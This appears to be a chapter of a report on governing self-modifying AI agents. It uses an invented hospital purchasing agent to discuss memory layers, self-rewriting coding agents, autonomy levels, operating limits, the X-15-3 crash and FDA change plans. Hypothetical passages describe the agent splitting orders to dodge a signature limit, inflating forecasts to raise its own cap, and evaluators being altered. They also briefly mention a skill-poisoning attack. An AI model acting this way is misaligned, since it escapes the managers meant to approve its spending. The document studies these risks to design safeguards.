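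For the hospital group, the division between model and scaffold mostly determines who can change what. Only the provider can retrain the model, while the agent can rewrite parts of its own scaffold at any time. Scaffold changes are generally easy to reverse, but changes to memory are an important exception.

### Five layers and a score

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides a long-running agent into five layers. The first is pretraining, which gives the model its basic abilities. The second is the further training that shapes its default behaviour, including what it refuses to do. The third is the "self-narrative", a file describing the agent's role and character that the software loads into every interaction. The fourth is memory. The fifth is any later change to the weights that the agent's own behaviour helps to cause, such as the purchasing agent's monthly retraining.

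Tallam then scores how hard each layer is to govern:

$$g = \frac{\mu \, c \, (1 - r)}{o + 0.05}$$

Here $\mu$ is how often the layer changes, $c$ is how strongly it affects behaviour downstream, $r$ is how reversible it is and $o$ is how observable it is, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The 0.05 keeps the score finite for a layer that nobody can observe.

| Layer | Change rate | Downstream coupling | Reversibility | Observability | Governance load |
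|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Post-training alignment | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description file | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Later weight changes | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

For memory, the calculation is

$$g = \frac{0.70 \times 0.80 \times (1 - 0.35)}{0.55 + 0.05} = \frac{0.364}{0.60} \approx 0.61$$

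and for the self-description file it is

$$g = \frac{1.00 \times 0.50 \times (1 - 0.95)}{1.00 + 0.05} = \frac{0.025}{1.05} \approx 0.02$$

The self-description file changes faster than any other layer, yet it has the lowest score, about a twenty-fifth of memory's. Anyone can open the file, compare it with last week's version and restore the old text. A reviewer can read every memory entry and still not know how strongly each will affect later decisions.

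Most of the gap comes from reversibility. Making the file as reversible as memory, with nothing else changed, would raise its score from 0.02 to about 0.31. Making it as observable as memory instead would raise the score only to about 0.04.

Tallam, who works for the company Kamiwaza AI, chose these values for illustration and calls the formula "a conceptual instrument, not a calibrated benchmark". The ranking is therefore only as reliable as these guesses. The explanation of why speed alone is a poor guide seems sound whatever the exact values.

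The formula has weaknesses that better numbers wouldn't fix. It multiplies by the rate of change, so a rare change gets a low score even if it's drastic. Replacing the purchasing agent's base model once a year could alter everything it does, yet the pretraining layer scores only 0.07. The formula also measures whether people can reverse the layer, but not whether they can undo what happened in the meantime. The hospital group can delete a bad ordering routine in seconds, but it will still own the 9,000 catheters (an invented figure) that the routine bought.

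The layers also affect one another. A self-description that favours quick decisions changes which events the agent stores in memory, and those memories can outlast the description. When Tallam restored the old description in a small experiment, much of the changed behaviour remained. Tallam concludes that people should base how often they review the system on the deepest layer that is still changing. They would then review the purchasing agent monthly, to match its retraining, even though its notes change all day. It seems better to give each layer its own review schedule.

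A bigger gap for the hospital group is that none of the five layers covers tools, skills or the agent's own code, so the table has no row for the purchasing agent's ordering routines, perhaps the most important thing the agent writes.

### How a note becomes a standing rule

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does include tools, skills and workflows. The survey draws on 683 papers and follows a single piece of stored information as it moves between layers, because the same words can be harmless in one layer and dangerous in another.

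Chen and colleagues give the example of the sentence "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more". On a web page, it is an untrusted claim. In the agent's long-term memory, it becomes a preference that returns in later sessions. In a skill, meaning a stored procedure the agent can reuse, it becomes a decision rule, and in a template for tool calls it can directly affect purchases. The wording stays the same, but where it is stored may change how long it lasts (persistence), what it is allowed to influence (authority) and how many tasks or people it applies to (scope). Chen and colleagues also compare places of storage by how observable and reversible their contents are.

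They describe each move with a framework called SAVER, after the initials of its five parts:

- **Substrate** is where the information sits, such as a note or a routine.
- **Adaptation** is the operation performed on it. There are seven: add, abstract, activate, modify, forget, propagate and migrate.
- **Violation** is the safety property that the move breaks, such as a limit on scope or the record of where the information came from.
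- **Exposure** is where the failure becomes visible, for example in a tool call.
- **Response** is whatever can contain, repair or revoke the influence.

Chen and colleagues consider the first two parts together because an operation that is safe on one substrate may be unsafe on another. For example, a system does little harm by summarising a note for a person to read, but if it summarises the note into a rule that it uses to place orders, it may leave out the conditions under which the note was true.

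In a hypothetical case, a ward at one of the six hospitals is nearly out of saline in January. The ward manager asks the purchasing agent to order more from the quickest approved supplier, whatever the price. The agent saves a note of this, which is a harmless addition to its memory. In February it condenses several notes into one: this hospital values speed over cost for saline. In March it writes a routine that always picks the fastest saline supplier, and in April it copies the routine to the other five hospitals.

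A request about one ward in one week has become a permanent rule for six hospitals. Nobody attacked the system, and the agent's only mistake at each step was to drop a detail. In the framework's terms, the violation is a widening of scope and authority, and it shows up as an unusually expensive saline order. Deleting only the January note would leave the February statement and both sets of routines in place.

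Chen and colleagues call a move like the one in March a promotion and set four conditions for it to be safe. Someone or something with the right to authorise the new role must have done so. The original restrictions must still hold in the new setting. The agent must not have discarded evidence against the rule, and people must be able to trace the rule back to its source. The saline routine fails the first condition because the manager authorised a purchase but not a policy, and it fails the second because the emergency ended in January.

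Fast deliveries are evidence that the routine was useful in some cases, but the agent still needs permission to apply it everywhere. For the same reason, permission to store something should be separate from permission to act on it. The hospital group may want the agent to remember managers' remarks without turning them into rules.

Some research that Chen and colleagues review suggests that such moves also happen in real software. In one attack, called SkillJack, a planted behaviour persisted in a skill after the records it came from were gone. Much of this evidence comes from deliberate attacks, so it is a better guide to what can happen than to how often notes written in good faith turn into bad rules. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge a limit to tracing. When an agent summarises many notes at once, the link between a rule and its sources can be partly lost, and record-keeping cannot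 fully restore it.

The inventory's column on what else a layer affects is more important than it looks. For example, the entry for the agent's notes should show that routines draw on them. Otherwise, a person who corrects a note won't know to check the routines.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The purchasing agent writes routines that run inside a program its provider wrote. Some research systems also rewrite the program they run in. The best known is probably the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), named partly after the Gödel machine, an older theoretical idea for a system that would rewrite itself only when it could prove that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes a change and tests it.

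The software starts with one simple coding agent with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent analyses the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The software then tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well. Any agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent, because a weaker version may lead to a better one later.

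After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent improved by learning to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task before choosing the best.

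The underlying model's weights stayed the same, so the gains came entirely from the scaffold. The gains also carried over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best SWE-bench agent with a newer model, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent with the same model. A hospital group that tracked only the model's version number would miss changes of this size.

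Later systems have achieved much larger gains in the same way. The Darwin Gödel Machine bases each edit on a single agent's logs, usually from a failed task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lets an agent compare its attempts at different tasks, or its attempt with another agent's at the same task. With a fairly small open model, changes to the scaffold alone raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%.

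Other researchers have made more of the process editable. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by people determines what each agent tries to improve. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, put that procedure inside the program the agent can rewrite. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, also allowed changes to the evaluator, the AI judge that grades the agents' work.

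| System | Agent's code | Procedure for proposing changes | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Changes | Fixed | Fixed |
| Hyperagents | Changes | Changes | Fixed |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Changes | Changes | Changes at set points |

An evaluator that changes freely could become more lenient, so Iacob and colleagues keep it fixed for a period and replace it only if a challenger does better on a separate set of examples with known answers. When they replace it, they erase the scores that depended on the old evaluator. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, their system passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with a fixed evaluator.

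In the *Hyperagents* experiments, agents built themselves a persistent memory and a tool for tracking their own performance, neither of which was in the original program. An agent with enough freedom can therefore add a layer that wasn't on the list of what the system can change when somebody approved that list. The Red Queen work shows that the list should also include the measure of success, because if that measure changes, a rising score no longer means that the agent is getting better at the same thing.

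An agent's average score can rise on an unchanged test even as the agent starts failing tasks it once solved. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen evolved agents with their original versions, giving each agent eight tries at every task. Every evolved agent solved some tasks that its original had never solved, but failed all eight tries at others that its original had solved at least once. One agent's average success rate rose by 5.2 percentage points even though it no longer solved ten tasks that its original had.

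Some of this turnover is probably luck. An agent with a one-in-eight chance of solving a task will fail eight times in a row about a third of the time. But Wang and colleagues found differences in behaviour behind some of the larger shifts, such as agents that stopped too early or supplied incorrect details. A routine that improves the purchasing agent's glove orders might make its catheter orders worse, and the monthly average could hide the decline.

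Wang and colleagues also compared scaffolds that let the agent edit its source code with scaffolds that allowed changes only to prompts, skills, configuration and the software that coordinates the agent from outside. A provider can therefore keep some entries off the inventory by locking a layer before the agent starts work.

### Levels of autonomy describe the user

People often summarise how much freedom an agent has by giving it a level. Mitchell and colleagues base their levels on how much of the program the model controls. Feng and colleagues, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base theirs on the role of the user, who can be a person or another agent.

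At the first level, the user is an operator who makes the plans and asks the agent for help. At the second, the user is a collaborator who shares the work and can take over at any time. At the third, the user is a consultant whom the agent asks for advice and preferences while it takes the lead. At the fourth, the user is an approver who steps in only when the agent gets stuck or needs consent for an important action. At the fifth, the user is an observer who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

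Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent can still have a low level if its developer makes it consult someone before every action. They propose that an independent body issue autonomy certificates, each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, prompts, tools and working environment.

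The inventory describes what may change about the agent, whereas the levels describe what people do while it works. A first-level agent could therefore rewrite its memory every hour, while a fifth-level agent could run the same fixed program for ten years.

A change in one layer can also change the level without anyone deciding to change it. The managers are approvers for the purchasing agent's orders above €10,000. If the agent writes a routine that splits those orders into smaller ones below that limit, the managers become observers of purchases they used to approve, but the certificate still lists level four.

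Feng and colleagues partly foresee this. They say that a change to the tools, prompts, model or environment can invalidate a certificate, and they suggest faster renewal for minor updates. But an agent that writes two routines a week could invalidate its certificate a hundred times a year, and somebody would have to decide each time whether the update was minor. An inventory would make that decision easier, because the certifier could agree in advance which layers may change without renewal.

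Within the inventory, the levels can also describe people's role in changing each layer. The hospital group might be content to observe changes to the agent's notes but insist on approving changes to its routines.

### The purchasing agent's inventory

The completed list for the purchasing agent might look like this. All the details and figures are invented.

| Layer | Who can change it | How often | Visibility | Reversibility | What else it affects |
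|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, approval limit and supplier list | Managers | Four times a year | High: short text with a record of edits | High | Everything the agent does |
| Notes on suppliers and wards | The agent | 40 times a day | Medium: readable, but there are thousands | Low once routines draw on them | Routines and retraining data |
| Ordering routines | The agent | Twice a week | High, if someone reads them | High for the routine, low for orders already placed | Orders, notes and retraining data |
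| Tools and connections | Hospital IT staff | Once a month | High | High | What new routines can do |
| Model weights | The provider | Once a month | Low: only tests reveal a difference | Medium: the provider keeps old versions, but the hospitals can't restore them | How the agent interprets every other layer |
| Measure of success in retraining | The provider | Once a year | Low, unless the contract requires disclosure | High for the measure, low for models already trained on it | Model weights |

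Neither party could complete this table alone. The provider knows how it retrains the model but not which supplies are critical, and the hospital group may not know that the measure of success exists. Their contract is a sensible place to require the missing entries.

Observability depends partly on whether anyone reads the changes. Suppose the hospital group gives the ordering routines a change rate of 0.30, a coupling of 0.90 and a reversibility of 0.80 (again, invented figures). If a member of staff reads each new routine, observability might be 0.70, and Tallam's formula gives a load of about 0.07. If nobody reads them, observability might fall to 0.15, which raises the load to 0.27 for the same routines.

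The split orders show how a problem can spread from one row of the table to another. The agent first makes an accurate and useful note that large orders wait for a signature. It then writes the routine that splits them. The next retraining uses the results and treats the split orders as successes because they arrived sooner, so the new weights favour splitting even without the routine. The approval limit in the top row never changes, so a manager who checked only that row would find nothing wrong. The splitting might return even after a manager deleted the routine.

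The list will also go out of date if the agent creates a new place to store information, as the agents in the *Hyperagents* experiments did. Hospital IT staff can check for this by comparing the agent's files before and after a week's work. Any new file that the agent later reads needs its own row, even if the agent has so far stored only delivery times in it.

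## Setting limits on goals, permissions and effects

Once the hospital group knows which parts of its purchasing agent can change, it can set operating limits, meaning bounds on the agent's goals, permissions, resources and effects. It can limit how the agent adapts, for example by letting it vary the glove reserve only between seven and twenty-one days. Or it can limit what the agent does, however it has adapted, for example by having the payment system refuse any unsigned order above €10,000.

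In the earlier notation, where $f$ is the rule that determines the agent's behaviour, a limit on adaptation keeps $f$ within a set of rules that somebody has examined. A limit on effects does not restrict $f$ but checks each action before it happens.

Limits on adaptation make testing much easier. A tester can try glove reserves of seven, fourteen and twenty-one days and get a fair idea of everything in between. But the limits only work on layers that people can read, which excludes model weights. A tight range also loses some of the benefit of adapting, since a twenty-one-day reserve may be too small in an epidemic.

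A limit on effects works even if nobody understands how the agent has changed, so it suits changes to model weights and to routines that staff don't have time to read. But somebody has to foresee which effects are harmful and find a way to measure them. The limit must also allow ordinary work, and an agent can do a lot of damage without exceeding it.

### Ranked goals

One way to limit goals is to rank them. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, July 2026), a design for personal AI agents, proposes five levels. The right-hand column applies them to the purchasing agent, using invented examples.

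| Level | Yang's term | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safety constitution, which nobody can change | Never hide an order from the managers |
| 1 | Founding mission | Order supplies for the six hospitals |
| 2 | Owner goal | Keep wards stocked at the lowest cost, from approved suppliers |
| 3 | Improvement objective drawn from experience | Reduce late saline deliveries |
| 4 | Current task | Restock gloves at one hospital this week |

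Lower goals may narrow higher ones but not override them. If $A_k$ is the set of actions permitted at level $k$, one can write the rule as

$$A_4 \subseteq A_3 \subseteq A_2 \subseteq A_1 \subseteq A_0$$

An autonomous system narrows its owner's goal if it buys saline only from suppliers that deliver within two days, but it overrides that goal if it buys from a faster supplier that isn't on the approved list.

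The rule works well for prohibitions but less well for duties. Suppose the agent decides to buy saline only from suppliers that have never delivered late. This removes options and adds none, so it counts as narrowing. But if every supplier has been late at least once, the agent stops buying saline and the wards run out. Whoever checks a subgoal therefore also needs to check whether the remaining actions can still achieve the goal above it.

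Yang would let an agent adopt a subgoal without approval if the subgoal stays inside the "goal envelope", adds no permissions, has measurable success criteria, is limited in time or budget, and is reversible. The owner would have to approve any change to the founding mission, the privacy policy, the intended users, the ceiling on autonomy or the agent's external impact.

The split orders are a good test of these conditions. Suppose the agent proposes to keep every order under €10,000 for the next month so that supplies arrive sooner. This serves the goal of keeping wards stocked and needs no new permission, because the agent may already place orders of that size. Success is easy to measure in days, the month is a time limit, and the agent can go back to large orders afterwards. On a plain reading, the subgoal meets all five conditions. It also seems to raise the ceiling on autonomy and so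 need approval, but somebody has to notice that it does.

Yang suggests that everyday working agents should aim to minimise how often people have to intervene, provided that quality stays at or above a baseline and the agent remains safe. This target makes the problem worse, because splitting orders reduces interventions and so would improve the agent's score unless the safety tests checked for order splitting.

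If the agent judges whether a subgoal is within the limits, the limits depend on the system they are meant to control. A second AI model is more independent, but it may interpret the goal the same way the agent does, especially if the same company trained both. A manager would probably spot the split orders, but the point of automatic adoption is to spare managers such decisions. A reasonable compromise is for software to check permissions, deadlines and budgets, and for a manager to review any subgoal that would change how often the agent asks for approval.

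Careful wording alone cannot constrain a learning system. Yang's design stores the goals in a signed record, which protects the text from editing, but monthly retraining can still change how the model interprets it. Ranked goals are useful as instructions and as a standard for testers, but Yang's design doesn't rely on them alone. It also puts permissions, evaluation, audit records and the shutdown mechanism where the agent cannot change them. Yang reports no implementation of this design.

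### Permissions, budgets and tools

Separate software enforces the agent's permissions, so they can hold even when the agent misunderstands its goals. Yang would run this software under a different administrative identity and, for high-risk systems, on a separate machine. The software blocks any action that no rule permits and issues credentials that expire quickly and cover one narrow purpose. For example, the purchasing agent might get access to one supplier's ordering page for ten minutes. A separate control caps computing time, storage, network use and spending.

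Permissions can also grow when people combine agents. Suppose the purchasing agent can place orders and another agent can correct stock counts. An agent built from both could order goods that nobody needs and then change the count to hide the excess. Under Yang's rule, a combined agent starts with only the permissions that both parents had and the owner has approved. Here it could do neither job until someone granted the permissions again. The rule doesn't cover two separate agents that cooperate by exchanging messages, so their owner also has to limit the requests each may send the other.

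New tools and skills need testing before the agent can use them with real suppliers. Yang separates tests of a tool by itself from tests of the whole agent. A tool test checks, for example, how the tool handles malformed input, what side effects it has and whether it stays within its permissions. An ordering routine could pass all of these and still split orders. To catch that, testers would have to give the whole agent a €30,000 need in a copy of the stock system with no connection to suppliers, then look at all the resulting orders together. Yang would keep some tests hidden from the agent and regularly add others based on real failures.

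Yang's control software also blocks actions when a policy is missing, a credential has expired or the audit record is incomplete. Engineers call this failing closed. It is sensible for an agent that edits documents, but a hospital could run out of saline if an expired credential blocked an order. For critical supplies, a blocked order should go straight to a clerk.

### How an adaptive controller works

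Physical effects are harder to limit because some can't be postponed. The payment system can hold an order overnight, but an aircraft's tail is always in some position, and that position affects how the aircraft flies.

A flight controller compares how fast the aircraft is rotating with how fast the pilot wants it to rotate, and it moves a control surface in proportion to the difference:

$$\delta = k\,(q_m - q)$$

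Here $q_m$ is the desired pitch rate (how fast the nose should rise or fall), $q$ is the measured rate, $\delta$ is the tail correction and $k$ is the gain. With a gain of 0.3, an error of two degrees per second moves the tail by 0.6 degrees.

The right gain depends on the aircraft's speed and the density of the air. When an aircraft flies fast through dense air, a small tail movement turns it sharply, and a high gain makes the controller overcorrect in one direction and then the other until the aircraft shakes. Near the edge of the atmosphere, the same tail movement does almost nothing. An adaptive controller therefore changes the gain $k$ during the flight.

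The US Air Force began studying such controllers in 1956 and chose the X-15, a rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968, to test one properly. Only the third of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, carried the adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96. As NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains, the controller raised the gain until the control system was on the verge of oscillating, then tried to hold it there. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, reconstruct the calculation as

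$$y = |G_f\,\delta| - k_{set}$$

where $G_f$ is a filter that passes only the frequencies at which instability would appear, and $k_{set}$ is the amount of oscillation that the designers would tolerate. If $y$ was positive, the controller lowered the gain. Otherwise it raised it.

This method didn't require airspeed measurements or precise knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics, but the controller had to infer the tail's effectiveness from the size of one oscillation. Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* lists turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements as possible sources of a signal in the same frequency band, which could drive the gain too low. A large, slow signal could saturate the electronics and mask a real oscillation, causing the gain to rise too high.

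### The last flight of the X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 on its 65th flight, which was planned to peak at 250,000 feet. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline that draws on the accident board's 1968 report. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod began arcing and sent electrical noise through the aircraft for nearly three minutes. Management had not required environmental testing of experiments that it didn't consider critical to flight.

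Thompson and Welsh describe how the noise repeatedly drove the gain down. This would have mattered little within the atmosphere, because the X-15 handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But the gain also controlled small rockets that steered the aircraft where the air was too thin for the tail to work. The system switched them on when the average gain reached 90% of its maximum and off when it fell to 60%. This saved fuel, because high gain normally meant thin air. Because the noise held the gain down, the rockets were off for almost the whole ballistic part of the flight, and nothing in the cockpit showed this.

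NASA's engineers had seen a similar problem during development, when sharp stick movements lowered the gain enough to switch off the rockets. They filtered out large, slow signals and changed the switching logic so that short dips in gain no longer turned the rockets off. These fixes handled the pilot's movements but not electrical noise that lasted for minutes.

Adams rocked the wings for an experiment, banking further than planned, and the aircraft began to drift to the right. Shortly after the peak, he switched to a separate stick to control the rockets manually. His main attitude instrument was in a mode that pilots used only occasionally, and he apparently misread it and turned the aircraft further off course. Ground control told him his heading was "real good". By 240,000 feet, the X-15-3 was pointing at a right angle to its path, and it entered a spin.

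The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet. By then the gain had reached its maximum, because large commands and fast rotation had masked the signals that would normally have lowered it. As the air thickened, that gain became far too high. The tail surfaces began swinging back and forth through 20 degrees at 26 degrees per second, their maximum speed. These surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so Adams lost effective control of both. The aircraft broke up at around 60,000 feet, less than five minutes after launch, and Adams died.

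The gain had stayed within its permitted range, and the tail had moved no faster than its actuators allowed. Thompson and Welsh conclude that the system "functioned as designed", but that its designers had not considered this combination of conditions.

The adaptive controller was one cause among several. Barshi and colleagues put much of the blame on the untested experiment, and on the failure of the aircraft's displays and ground control to warn Adams. They think he could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. The final oscillation would probably not have happened if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to the manual stick. Such oscillations can also occur without adaptation. Tremant (1962), in *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System*, reports them with the X-15's earlier,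 non-adaptive system. But adaptation allowed the gain to reach a dangerous value without anyone choosing it.

The X-15 may not have needed an adaptive controller. Pilots preferred it during re-entry, but in most other phases of flight they rated the fixed-gain aircraft about as highly. Thompson and Welsh advise designers to make sure that an adaptive system has distinct advantages over a well-designed simpler one before accepting the extra complexity. The same advice applies to the hospital group, which may not need an agent that rewrites its glove orders every week.

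### What a modern design would change

Dydek and colleagues also designed a replacement controller. Its baseline uses gains that engineers calculate in advance for different flight conditions, and the adaptive part only adds corrections. A reference model describes how the aircraft should respond. The controller also measures more than the MH-96 did, including sideslip, the angle between where the nose points and where the aircraft is going.

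The most important change is probably in what the controller learns from. Dydek and colleagues describe the aircraft as

$$\dot{x} = Ax + B\Lambda\,\mathrm{sat}(\delta) + d$$

where $x$ is the aircraft's state, $A$ and $B$ describe its dynamics, $\Lambda$ is an unknown loss of control effectiveness and $d$ is a constant disturbance. The function $\mathrm{sat}$ caps the command at what the actuators can deliver. When a surface has reached its limit, the aircraft responds less than the controller commanded, and a simple adaptive rule could treat this as a reason to push harder. The new controller calculates how much of the error comes from the limit, subtracts it, and adapts only to the rest:

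$$e_u = e - e_\Delta$$

They tested both designs in simulation, representing the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The aircraft was lost with the reconstructed MH-96, but with the new controller it recovered and completed the manoeuvre. They conclude that "all of the 200 flights, without a single exception" would have been safe with a modern controller.

That claim is much stronger than the simulation supports. In Thompson and Welsh's account, the noise lowered the gain and switched off the rockets, but did not weaken one side of the tail. The simulation also limits how far a surface can move, which Dydek and colleagues set at 30 degrees either way, and a later version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), also handles limits on magnitude. But when the real aircraft's final oscillation began, its tail was well within 30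 degrees and already moving as fast as it could. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) presents a controller that accounts for both limits and keeps a simulated F-16 stable, though neither this design nor the earlier one would have corrected a misread instrument.

### What a stability guarantee assumes

Modern adaptive controllers often come with a mathematical proof of stability. The usual method, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, defines a quantity $V$, rather like stored energy, that combines the tracking error with the error in the controller's estimates. If the adaptation rule ensures that

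$$V \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \dot{V} \le 0$$

then $V$ can never grow, and the errors stay bounded.

The proof applies to the equations, so it holds for the aircraft only to the extent that the equations describe it accurately. Engineers usually assume that they know the form of the equations and that only some of the numbers are uncertain. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, prove that errors stay bounded if the commands change slowly enough, but a pilot in trouble may change them too quickly. Gibson and Annaswamy ignored the bending of the aircraft when they designed a controller, then added bending and time delays to the simulation to see whether it still worked. This is a sensible check, but it isn't part of the proof.

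A bounded error can also be large. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes flight tests in which engineers deliberately reduced a remotely piloted aircraft's stability in roll. The adaptive controller made large errors at first, then learned the new dynamics and flew well. The pilot could switch back to the stable configuration and had already climbed to a safe altitude, which left room for error. The purchasing agent has no such room unless the hospital group provides it, because the orders it places while learning cost real money.

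No such proof exists for the purchasing agent, since nobody has equations for how a language model will respond to its notes. But the hospital group can tighten the limits when the agent's measurements become unreliable, which nobody did for the X-15-3. *Governance & Autonomy* (Gharib, Lollini and colleagues, 2020) proposes rules of this kind, using the example of overtaking on a two-lane road. A driver who can see the road decides freely. If fog hides the road and the driver relies on roadside sensors, the car's assistance system may monitor and warn. If the driver cannot overtake safely even with that information, the system may prevent the manoeuvre. In the same way, if a ward's stock scanner fails and the agent has to rely on a nurse's count, the hospital could warn a manager about each order. If there is no reliable count, it could require a signature for every order.

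### Numerical limits for the purchasing agent

The hospital group might choose these limits. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Limit | Value | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single order without a signature | €10,000 | One large purchase | A purchase split into several orders |
| All orders for one product at one hospital within seven days, without a signature | €10,000 | Split orders | A build-up over several weeks |
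| Stock plus open orders for one product, across all six hospitals | Six weeks' use | A slow build-up | Dependence on one supplier |
| One supplier's share of a product over 90 days | 60% | Dependence on one supplier | Two suppliers that use the same factory |

Suppose the group has only the first two limits. Each hospital uses €3,000 of catheters a week, and the agent has learned to order more when deliveries are late. The main supplier reaches full capacity and falls behind, so every Monday the agent orders €9,000 of catheters for each hospital. The larger orders lengthen the supplier's queue and delay deliveries further, so the agent keeps placing €9,000 orders.

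After eight weeks the agent has placed 48 orders worth €432,000, while the hospitals have used €144,000 of catheters. The group has ordered €288,000 more than it has used, which is sixteen weeks' supply at the current rate, and some of the catheters may expire before anyone needs them. Every order was below €10,000, went to an approved supplier and had a plausible reason, but no manager approved the total.

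The supplier at full capacity resembles a control surface at its limit. Ordering more cannot make the factory faster, but the agent could mistake a late delivery for a reason to order more. A similar remedy could be to subtract the delay that the supplier's known capacity explains and have the agent learn only from the remaining delay.

The six-week limit would work even without that improvement. Six weeks' use is worth €108,000. If the group starts with two weeks' stock, worth €36,000, the first Monday's orders bring the total to €90,000, and a week's use reduces it to €72,000. On the second Monday the agent can place four more orders, which reach the limit, and the payment system blocks the fifth. The blocked order may be for the hospital with the fewest catheters, so it should go to a manager who can move stock between hospitals.

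This limit depends on who calculates "six weeks' use". If the figure comes from the agent's forecast, the agent can raise its limit by predicting higher demand, without appearing to change any rule. The payment system should use the hospitals' records of past consumption, which the agent cannot edit. A manager should adjust the figure when an epidemic makes past consumption a poor guide.

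## Approving changes before they take effect

Operating limits cap the damage a change can do, but they don't show whether the change is any good. The purchasing agent could write a routine that stays within every limit and still leaves a ward short of catheters, so someone has to decide which changes may take effect. The hospital group can freeze the agent, approve each change separately, approve a change plan in advance, or let the agent adapt freely and monitor the results. A change plan sets out which changes a system may undergo later, how people will test them, and when they will refuse them.

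### Freeze, review, plan or monitor

| Option | Safety | Delay | Lost improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the system | Old test results still describe the system, but the world around it moves on | None, since nothing changes | All of it |
| Approve each change | Good, if reviewers can keep up | Weeks or months for every change | Small improvements that don't justify an application |
| Approve a change plan | Depends on how well the plan and its tests fit the later changes | Long at the start, short afterwards | Useful changes that nobody foresaw |
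| Adapt freely under monitoring | Harm can occur before anyone notices it | None | Little |

Medical regulators often favor freezing. *A decade of review in global regulation and research*, published in 2025, reports that the Chinese and Japanese authorities tend to approve locked algorithms, and that a manufacturer with a real improvement must go through a lengthy new application. A frozen purchasing agent would also get worse as conditions changed, for instance when two of its suppliers merged.

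China does not let medical devices learn during use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026). Its regulator normally treats any change to the algorithm itself as major, which means a new submission. Retraining on new data is major only if it makes performance better or worse by a statistically significant amount. This rule seems to give manufacturers a reason to run small tests, because a small difference is less likely to reach statistical significance in them.

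Approving each change works badly when changes come faster than decisions. Suppose a review of the purchasing agent's retrained model takes six weeks. The provider retrains the model every month, so the next version is ready before the hospital group has decided on the last one. The agent also writes about a hundred routines a year, and a reviewer with that many to read will probably start to skim.

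A system can be left to adapt freely when its changes do little harm, show their effects quickly and are easy to undo. The agent's notes on delivery times might qualify, as long as the agent cannot turn them into routines without a further check. A new way of ordering catheters does not qualify, because a problem might go unnoticed until the catheters run out.

### The three parts of an FDA change plan

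The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system of change plans. It proposed them for AI devices in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in 2022. Ordinarily, a manufacturer needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a "predetermined change control plan", it can describe such changes in its original application and make them later without applying again. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced a version from December 2024. Manufacturers can use a plan in all three main kinds of device application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025), but plans are optional.

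FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the December 2024 version, explains that a plan starts with a description of modifications. The description lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also states whether people or software will make the change, and whether the change will reach every device or only those at some hospitals. FDA recommends including a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Typical examples are retraining on more data, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving results for a particular group of patients. The device must keep its intended use.

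The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers four matters:

- how the manufacturer will collect data and keep the test cases away from the people developing the model;
- which parts of the model it may retrain, and what triggers retraining;
- which statistical tests and pass marks the new version must meet, compared with both the original version and the latest one;
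- how users will receive the update and learn what has changed.

FDA also recommends a refusal rule. According to Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the December 2024 text, the protocol should state that the manufacturer will record a failed evaluation and not make the change. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan. That is reasonable if somebody loaded the wrong file, but repeated testing weakens a pass mark. If a test wrongly passes a bad version one time in twenty, ten independent attempts give that version a chance of

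$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

of passing at least once.

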